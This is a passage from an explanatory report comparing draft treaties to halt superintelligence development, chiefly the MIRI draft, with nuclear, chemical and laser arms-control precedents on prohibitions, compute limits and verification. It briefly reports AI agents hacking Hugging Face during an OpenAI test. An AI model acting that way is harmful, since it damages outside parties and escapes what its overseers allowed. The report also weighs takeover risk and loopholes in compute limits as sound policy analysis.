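| Trigger | Standing ban | Later protocols, with some duties from the start | Pause if testers find unacceptable risk | Standing ban |
| Limits | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | For the negotiators and later protocols | One compute threshold, with the number left to safety institutes | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, prior approval above 10^22, restrictions on research |
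| Verifying body | Agency left to later talks | New international institution | National safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | Technical body, alongside separate American and Chinese efforts |
| Voting | No rule | No drafted clause | No drafted clause | Consensus of the council, at first the United States and China |
| Enforcement | National measures, with reports to the UN Security Council | Mechanisms to be specified at the start | Each state makes its developers pause | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |
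| Final clauses | Nearly complete; six months' notice to leave | No drafted clause | No drafted clause | Twelve months' notice to leave; nothing on signature, ratification or entry into force |

Scher and colleagues expect any adoption of their agreement to be gradual. They describe six stages, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and both countries begin tracking AI chips. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce major training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the full agreement takes effect. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make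 superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for building it safely.

The early stages are easier to begin because they require little of anyone, but they take time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years of preliminary talks, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP with about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP (10^24 ÷ 3^4), which is barely above the level at which the draft's monitoring begins.

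### The case for and against a halt

Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Developers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line, and no one can confidently predict how a trained system will act in a new situation.

They say a halt has to be global because one uncontrolled system anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up after about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up after a couple of years.

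They rely heavily on the claim that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Expert opinion partly supports this figure. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents did not go that high. A smaller chance could still justify drastic action, since the loss would be total, but the downsides of a halt would then matter more.

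Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal has substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful abilities that more advanced AI might bring, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could make exceptions for narrow uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This would preserve much of what people now do with AI, but discoveries that need a more capable general system would have to wait. Someone who expects such systems to cure diseases will also expect people to die because of the delay.

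Smaller states have a different reason to object. The United States and China would at first hold the only seats on the council and could amend the agreement for every party, whereas under the Vienna Convention's default rule an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Either country could also veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues answer that the two countries lead the field, that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that other states could negotiate for seats. These reasons explain why the United States and China might accept the arrangement better than they explain why India or Brazil would.

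The controls on research are the most intrusive part. Officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but defend these because the computation that developers need is falling threefold each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. A single invention can also reduce the necessary computation suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

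It is doubtful that governments could enforce such a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research, perhaps few enough to track. But they also estimate that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and they accept that a new approach might need only a few researchers and common hardware. To guard against this possibility, a government would have to watch many more people than the draft suggests.

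They respond to the charge that these powers invite authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This assumes someone could control it, which they consider unlikely in their main argument. Still, they can fairly say that control by a few people and control by nobody are both bad outcomes, and that a halt would prevent both.

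Some people who share the fears of Scher and colleagues would prefer a shorter pause, with AI systems doing much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be too weak to solve alignment, and that stronger ones might already be dangerous. Critics could also call the draft too lenient because it leaves the world's AI chips in existence, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the milder rule to balance benefits and drawbacks, but that the balance may not be optimal.

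All of this assumes that governments want a halt. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one. MIRI replied in May 2026 that a lack of political will is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't." It said that a crisis or near miss, public pressure, or better-informed policymakers might change the situation. Governments have often reversed themselves suddenly, but many proposed treaties never found a sponsor. Waiting for a crisis is dangerous if the first one could be fatal, so the plan depends on a near miss or on persuasion.

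Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers think treaties on AI are out of reach for now, because the great powers are rivals and negotiation and ratification are slow. These researchers would build on voluntary standards, declarations and existing bodies, which governments can use immediately and which may prepare the way for a treaty. But none of these would stop a company or government determined to continue.

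A treaty could break down even after it takes effect. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders could have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

### Governments in September 2026

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared on 21 September that humans must keep control of AI. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test.

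The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. The French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

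These requests are closer to the first two stages of MIRI's path than to its agreement. A declaration about human control does not require anyone to stop a training run. Common testing standards would help under any of the proposals, but they matter most to a conditional treaty, where a developer's permission to continue depends on the test result. No government appears to have proposed any of the private drafts for negotiation.

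Trump's refusal matters more for the MIRI draft than the 22 signatures, because the draft cannot work without the United States. A week after refusing, he signed the White House accord, which gives no other government a role.

Aguirre welcomed the speeches but asked for measures that each country could take immediately. He wanted licences for AI companies, liability when their systems cause serious harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. A country with a large market could do all of this alone. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. A national law would do much less to stop these, because developers in other countries could keep working on them.

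The Hugging Face hack also points to a gap in drafts that mainly control training. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running their existing models, including any capable of such an attack. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures than those in their draft. They give this as a reason to stop before anyone trains such a model.

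## The central obligation: prohibitions, definitions and numerical limits

Each full draft centres on a prohibition, which lawyers call the operative clause. Its wording determines what counts as a breach and how early other states can recognize one, which matters most when the harm may be irreversible.

### The parts of a prohibition

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has two operative clauses because it gives two groups of states different duties. Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states and Article II binds everyone else. Article II has the usual parts. It names who is bound ("each non-nuclear-weapon State Party"), uses a verb of commitment ("undertakes not to"), lists the forbidden acts (mainly receiving, manufacturing or otherwise acquiring) and identifies the object, nuclear weapons "or other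 nuclear explosive devices". That last phrase extends the ban to nuclear explosives that a government says are for peaceful uses, such as excavating harbours.

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

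The prohibitions in Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have gaps. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help a non-nuclear state build weapons, but it doesn't stop them from helping each other, and the United States has continued to help Britain. Article II also doesn't expressly forbid one non-nuclear state to help another.

The NPT leaves "manufacture" undefined. In 1968 an American official, William Foster, told the Senate that building a prototype bomb would be a breach, but that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under inspection would not. A state can therefore lawfully come close to building a weapon, and other governments have to infer its purpose from what it does.

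Treaties bind states, so a ban that also has to stop companies and individuals must require states to impose it on them. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* compares two versions of this duty. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit the weapons anywhere within its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to have criminal laws that also cover its nationals abroad. The MIRI draft requires each party to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions", which makes it less clear whether the ban covers citizens abroad.

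Under Article I of the MIRI draft, a party both "prohibits and prevents" such development. A state can prohibit something by passing a statute, but preventing it is harder. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all means reasonably available, which a state can fulfil even if genocide still occurs. If the same reading applied here, a government that had done everything it reasonably could would not be in breach if a hidden laboratory succeeded. This is fair to governments, but the draft assumes that a single success would be fatal.

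### Purpose instead of a list

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention commits each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide by NACWC, India's authority for the convention. This wording rules out chemical retaliation, a right that many states had reserved under the 1925 ban on using poison gas.

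Prohibited items are harder to define than prohibited acts. Banning chlorine would be absurd because water companies use it to kill germs, even though armies have also used it as a weapon. Banning a fixed list of poisons would encourage chemists to invent one that is not on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead applies a test of purpose, known as the general purpose criterion. It defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

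The condition on types and quantities keeps the test from depending entirely on a government's stated intentions. A government could hold a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it couldn't justify a warehouse full that way. To support the test, the convention limits each party to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, so it already banned the use of the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018. The agent was not on the convention's lists, which determine what parties must declare and open to inspection. States added such agents to the lists in changes that took effect in 2020.

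A purpose test suits advanced AI less well. People who fill shells with nerve gas intend to hurt someone, but a company could build a superintelligence to cure diseases and still lose control of it. A ban that depended on hostile intent would not stop that company from building it.

### A ban before deployment

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. States adopted it on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*), and it has been in force since 30 July 1998 (UN treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). Its adoption came barely in time, as a Chinese manufacturer had shown such a weapon at an arms fair earlier in 1995.

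The protocol prohibits parties only from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. Rangefinders and other military lasers that might blind someone by accident remain legal. The protocol defines "permanent blindness" as eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes, which an optician can test.

A party may still develop, build and store these lasers, which is tolerable because they do no harm until someone fires them. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent but point out that similar wording would not stop anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. Their Article I therefore bans any activity that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Banning earlier steps gives other states more time to react but also prohibits more harmless work.

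### A number as the limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The cap was a real restriction because both countries had conducted many larger tests in the previous decade, as *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 American government document, reports.

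A numerical limit avoids arguments about whether a test was "large", but somebody still has to measure its yield. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet negotiators pointed out that a weapon with a predicted yield of 145 kilotons might turn out stronger and break the limit by mistake. The two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The understanding, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also committed both sides to make every effort to comply fully.

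Neither country ratified the treaty for years, though both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations based on seismic readings. Many seismologists thought the administration was overestimating the size of the explosions, because the rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification rules.

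A cap on AI training is easier to stay under than a cap on explosions, because a developer can count operations as a training run proceeds and halt it before the limit, while nobody can stop a bomb at 150 kilotons. An AI treaty may therefore not need a similar tolerance, and the MIRI draft has none. Its inspectors and the developer would still have to agree on the count.

### "Shall not" and "does not"

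Article I on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website provides that each party "shall not develop" superintelligence. The November 2025 paper changes this to "does not develop", which forbids the same act but makes the duty less clear.

"Shall" is the ordinary word for a duty in an English-language treaty. "Undertakes" also creates a duty, and the International Court of Justice has described it as a formal promise by which a state binds itself. "Should" normally makes a recommendation, and American negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate talks insisted that it replace one "shall". British government guidance reserves "shall" and "undertake" for treaties and recommends "will" for understandings that are not meant to bind.

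Weaker wording can also be useful in a binding treaty. In the NPT's preamble, the parties declare "their intention" to end the nuclear arms race. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* calls the preamble's commitment to disarmament "vague and undefined".

"Does not" is unusual wording for a central prohibition. In English legal drafting, the present tense more often states a fact or a legal effect, as when the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty "does not create" duties for an outside state without its consent. A government accused of a breach could argue that "does not develop" merely describes the parties' policy. The article's heading, "Primary Purpose", would slightly strengthen that argument. However, French drafters regularly use the present tense for duties, and treaties often have a French text with equal authority.

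The argument would probably fail before an international court. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister denied having intended one. The court looked at the text's contents and how it had come about. A text with inspections, a withdrawal clause and provision for the use of force would be hard to present as a description.

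But the paper also words its obligations inconsistently. A party "agrees to ban" large training runs, "shall report" smaller ones and "must not assist" prohibited research. Interpreters often assume that a change of wording is deliberate, so they could conclude that the duty to report a training run is firmer than the duty not to build a superintelligence.

The choice of verb can also matter in national courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the UN Charter provision under which each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions of the International Court of Justice was not directly enforceable in American courts. It noted that the provision did not use "shall" or "must". Using "shall" throughout the MIRI draft would have no drawback and would remove one argument against enforcing it in national courts.

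In both versions, Article I requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in states outside the agreement. This obligation is weak because a party can meet it by doing nothing.

### Superintelligence and presumed intent

Article II of the MIRI draft defines superintelligence as any AI whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because the definition depends on what a system could do rather than how it works, a developer cannot escape it by inventing a new design. But nobody can safely run the decisive test, so two governments could examine the same unfinished system and disagree about what it would be able to do.

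The next paragraph of Article II requires the parties to assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV without explicit authorization. This makes a violation easier to prove, because an accuser needs evidence of the size of the training run, not of what the developer wanted or what the finished system could do. Drug laws in several countries similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a set weight is a dealer, though the accused can usually try to prove otherwise. The draft doesn't say whether a state could do the same, which is a serious omission because such a finding could lead to sanctions or military action.

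The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A hospital group that trained an oversized model to read scans would count as seeking superintelligence unless it had an exemption. Scher and colleagues would accept some such errors because they consider the opposite error fatal. A government that did not share their estimate of the danger would probably want the right to rebut the presumption.

It is also unclear which limits trigger the presumption. Article IV bans the largest training runs but requires only approval for medium-sized ones. If breaching either limit triggers the presumption, a company that ran sixteen H100s at full speed for two weeks without approval would be presumed to be building something capable of destroying humanity.

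### The compute limits

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that, so they limit computation instead.

Their main limits are 10^24 FLOP for any training run and 10^23 FLOP for *post-training*, the training a model receives after its first, general training. Any new training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Between 50 and 100 such models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and companies had published many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them.

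A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing. The website version is more lenient because it lets the developer proceed if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days or ask for more time.

A separate hardware limit requires any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. According to a note to Article II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the limit is twice what the book called clearly safe.

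The hardware limit is meant to make a forbidden training run too slow on unmonitored chips. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) for each H100, the calculation for sixteen is:

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Multiplying by ten and a hundred gives the times for the larger limits. If the chips run at half their maximum speed, all of these times double.

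| Training computation | Rule in the MIRI draft | Sixteen H100s at full use | At half use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval required above this level | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training banned above this level | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training banned above this level | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues also give 7.3 days and two years. They assume an 8-bit format, which makes an H100 about twice as fast, but they also assume 50% utilization, which cancels out the gain in speed. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't halve the official total by switching formats.

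Two years is a long time to hide a training run, and the model might be obsolete by the end. The limit on post-training is much easier to break. Someone with $500,000 worth of chips, all legally unmonitored, could post-train a powerful public model past the 10^23 FLOP limit in about ten weeks. Lowering the hardware limit to eight H100s, which Scher and colleagues say may be necessary, would double that time but require monitoring many more owners.

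Someone could also combine small groups of chips. Fifty groups of sixteen would reach 10^24 FLOP in about fifteen days if they worked together without losing speed. In practice they would take longer, because ordinary internet connections carry data far more slowly than the cables inside a data centre. Combining them would be illegal, because the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", but inspectors would have to discover that fifty apparently separate owners were cooperating.

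The limits apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could train a model in a hundred stages of slightly under 10^22 FLOP each, none of which needs approval, and reach almost 10^24. The same method could take an older model far past the limit on post-training. A party that encouraged this would be acting in bad faith, but a company would be bound only by its national law, which might have the same gap. A rule that counted all the computation that goes into a model, including any model it was built from, would close the gap.

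### New methods and restricted research

All these limits are based on the assumption that dangerous systems need a great deal of training compute. More efficient training will gradually weaken any fixed cap, but a completely new method could make it irrelevant at once. If a dangerous system needed only 10^20 FLOP, it would fall below every limit and the presumption would never apply. The parties would again have to argue about what the system could do and what its makers intended.

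Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't a training run under Article II, and the FLOP limits in Article IV don't apply.

Under the draft, developers may use only techniques on an approved list when a run exceeds 10^22 FLOP. This is a strong protection against new methods because it excludes techniques not yet invented, which a list of forbidden techniques would miss. However, a safer way to train AI would also be illegal at this scale until officials approved it. The list doesn't apply to smaller runs, so an inventor could develop a new method there without telling anyone.

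Article VIII is meant to stop the research itself. The website version covers any change to the methods behind leading models that makes them more capable or efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The definition is clear but so broad that a programmer who made a chatbot one per cent cheaper to run could be doing restricted research.

The November 2025 version is narrower. It restricts training methods that would "significantly" increase abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to get there. It permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if the work doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence. These restrictions would affect fewer researchers, but it would be harder for researchers to know whether their work was covered.

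Small improvements show the difficulty because they compound. If each of twenty papers reduces the computation needed for training by 10 per cent, no single paper looks dramatic, but together they reduce it to 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, of the original amount. This eightfold reduction is slightly more than the estimated effect of the transformer.

The transformer would have been hard to classify. Google researchers presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, which looks like a specific application. Its importance for general AI became clear later, so an official deciding in advance whether to permit the work would have needed to foresee it.

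The paper's hardware restrictions remain broad. They cover the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making "AI-relevant" chips or their components, however small the gain. Factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips, so the restrictions could also slow the development of ordinary electronics. The definition of AI is broad too, and Scher and colleagues concede that it should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards other routes to superintelligence.

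The draft assigns hard cases to a research office within the technical body. The office would sort restricted work into research it monitors and research it prohibits, and it could answer researchers' questions and revise the categories. This is probably better than trying to write a perfect definition, but it gives officials considerable power over science.

American nuclear secrecy law is the nearest precedent Scher and colleagues offer. Since 1946 it has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works privately and has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

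Researchers would also need protection from punishment for honest mistakes. The MIRI draft requires penalties for restricted research but doesn't specify what the offender must have known. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* has wording that could be adapted. Under it, a person commits a crime only by acting "knowingly", and has a defence if they reasonably believed the conduct was allowed. Because the categories in Article VIII are so uncertain, that defence would often succeed unless the research office had already published a ruling on the kind of work in question.

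## Verification clauses

A limit on training runs is of little use if other governments can't find out who has exceeded it. Verification clauses give them ways to find out, and most arms control treaties use these in roughly the same order. A state declares what it has and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors visit regularly to check the accounts against what is there. If something looks wrong, another state or the inspecting agency asks for an explanation. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, inspectors may go at short notice to a place the state never declared. Finally, somebody decides whether the state has complied.

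### The standard safeguards agreement

The clearest working example of model articles is the standard text for the inspection agreements, known as safeguards agreements, that the NPT requires of non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's board approved the text in 1971, and it is usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

The text binds a state only through that state's own agreement with the agency. The same is true of the agency's older rules, which are reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency and the state add the state's name and a few details to the text, the board approves the result, and the two sides sign it.

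The state then sends the agency an initial report on all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. Inspectors check this baseline early because every later account depends on it. The agency divides each plant into areas and calculates a balance for each one:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

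An area that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and ends with 104 kg has 1 kg unaccounted for. The cause is often a measurement error or residue in the pipes. The agency compares the missing amount with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. In a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a one per cent error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone is therefore not enough in the largest plants, and the agency also relies on seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues quote agency figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras worldwide.

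Routine inspectors go to agreed points in declared plants. INFCIRC/153 also lets the agency request a special inspection if the information a state provides isn't enough for the agency to do its job. The agency has rarely used this power. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and soon announced that it was leaving the NPT.

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board of Governors can act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The board doesn't have to prove that a state diverted material, so a state can face action solely for withholding information from inspectors. This wording would suit an AI treaty, since proof of a forbidden system might arrive too late to be useful.

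### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a standard agreement in force from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. They missed a secret programme that included a large effort to enrich uranium. Iraq did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no reason to enter. In June 1991, after the UN Security Council had given them far wider access, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

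The inspectors had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but not that it was complete. The IAEA acknowledges in a booklet on stronger safeguards that the system had concentrated on what states declared. From 1992 its board insisted that the agency verify that declarations were both correct and complete.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) describes how the agency strengthened its safeguards. Staff first separated the measures that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking swabs inside declared plants for traces of undeclared work, from those that needed new consent. A committee of 61 states then met four times between July 1996 and April 1997 to negotiate a model text for the second group. It worked from a chair's draft that included alternative wordings wherever states disagreed. The board approved the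 Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997, about six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

Countries with large civil nuclear industries had resisted. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain complained that the new burdens would not apply to the United States, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They dropped their objections after President Clinton promised to apply the measures at home as fully as the NPT allowed.

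A state with an Additional Protocol must declare to the IAEA its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, as well as its nuclear research and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017). It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any of them, which closes the gap that Iraq used at Tuwaitha. The state normally gets 24 hours' notice, but only two hours' if inspectors are already at the site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors can also collect environmental samples at places the state has not declared.

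The protocol limits the agency's powers, as the states on the committee wanted. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state reports. Under "managed access", a state can hide commercial or military secrets during a visit as long as the inspectors can still do their work. If it can't let them take samples at an undeclared place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, perhaps at a neighbouring site.

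The foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* requires each protocol with a state that has a comprehensive agreement (the INFCIRC/153 type) to contain all the model's measures, so the state can't choose among them. This is the main advantage of a standard agreement over the menu of options that the Council of Europe gave the parties to its AI convention. But a state can still delay or decline the whole protocol. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that the IAEA's board approved Australia's protocol and Australia signed it on the same day, 23 September 1997. It took effect that December. The board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria didn't sign it until 2018 and hadn't brought it into force by the end of 2024.

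By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols. Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements. According to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol had reached 140 by June 2026, after Somalia and Guinea joined.

Most governments regard the Additional Protocol as voluntary until a state brings it into force. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, quotes a draft NPT conference text that calls joining a "sovereign decision", and reports that Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards. Supporters reply that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't do its job without it. VERTIC, a London-based verification group, argues in *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011) that the IAEA is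 much less able to detect undeclared work without the protocol's extra measures.

The agency's yearly findings support this. For 31 states without a protocol, it could conclude only that their declared material had stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Energy Jobline (2025). It can draw the "broader conclusion", that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, only for states with a protocol, and only after years of evaluation. According to a 2026 EU statement to the board, 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation.

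A mistake in a model text can also last a long time. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual checks. In 2005 the board decided that the original version was a weakness and approved a stricter one, but states that had already signed kept the old text until they agreed to change it. Almost twenty years later, 15 states still had the original, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and the agency draws no safeguards conclusions for them. The MIRI draft also exempts small holders, but its technical body could lower the sixteen-chip limit for every party at once, whereas it would have to ask each state to agree if the exemption were in separate agreements.

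### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, routinely inspects both, along with parts of the civilian chemical industry. If one party doubts another's compliance, Article IX encourages them to talk first, and a party that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer.

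Article IX also gives every party the right to request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" under another party's control, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote within 12 hours that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

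This right is in Article IX of the convention, though Scher and colleagues cite it as "Part IX". Anyone who copies the mechanism needs both the article, which contains the limit on the council's power, and Part X of the separate Verification Annex, which contains the timetable and detailed procedure.

Under Part X, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, so with the minimum notice, up to five days can pass between notification and entry. Inspectors then have 84 hours unless both sides agree to more. As in the nuclear protocol, the state can manage access by covering equipment, removing papers or letting the inspectors choose a sample of rooms. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it withheld is unrelated to chemical weapons.

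No party requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997–2025), despite many accusations. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. If inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent, even if it moved the evidence. Governments have preferred private talks or have invited the OPCW to help investigate on their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning.

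Supporters argue that the right to request an inspection can deter cheating even if no one uses it, since no government can be sure that a secret site will stay off limits. This may be true, but deterrence weakens each time a state makes a serious accusation and doesn't request an inspection. A state that requests one still faces political consequences, even if the rules make inspections easy to start. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by letting its technical staff start some inspections themselves, as IAEA staff can under the Additional Protocol.

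### A register of chips

Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft apply the nuclear sequence to AI chips. Within 120 days, each party must give the technical body a register of every cluster above the sixteen-H100 limit, listing its location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and how they connect to each other. All these clusters must be in declared facilities by the same deadline. Parties must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, they must give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction.

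The search would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. The baseline would therefore be least reliable for data centres just above the legal limit, where most owners are likely to be.

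The 120 days must also cover any construction needed to house relocated chips. Scher and colleagues consider a staged timetable in which the largest data centres come under monitoring within ten days and those above 10,000 chips within the next thirty. This would bring the most dangerous clusters under control sooner, but it would give a dishonest government more time with the rest.

Article VI covers new chips. The technical body would track them from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop wherever tracking wasn't possible. AI chips are easier to monitor than many other technologies because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors used in AI chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to their production. They add that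 China is building its own supply chain, which may make monitoring harder.

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is running an existing model (inference) or carrying out forbidden training, so Article VII requires continuous checks at declared sites. The methods can include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the technical body can't get enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

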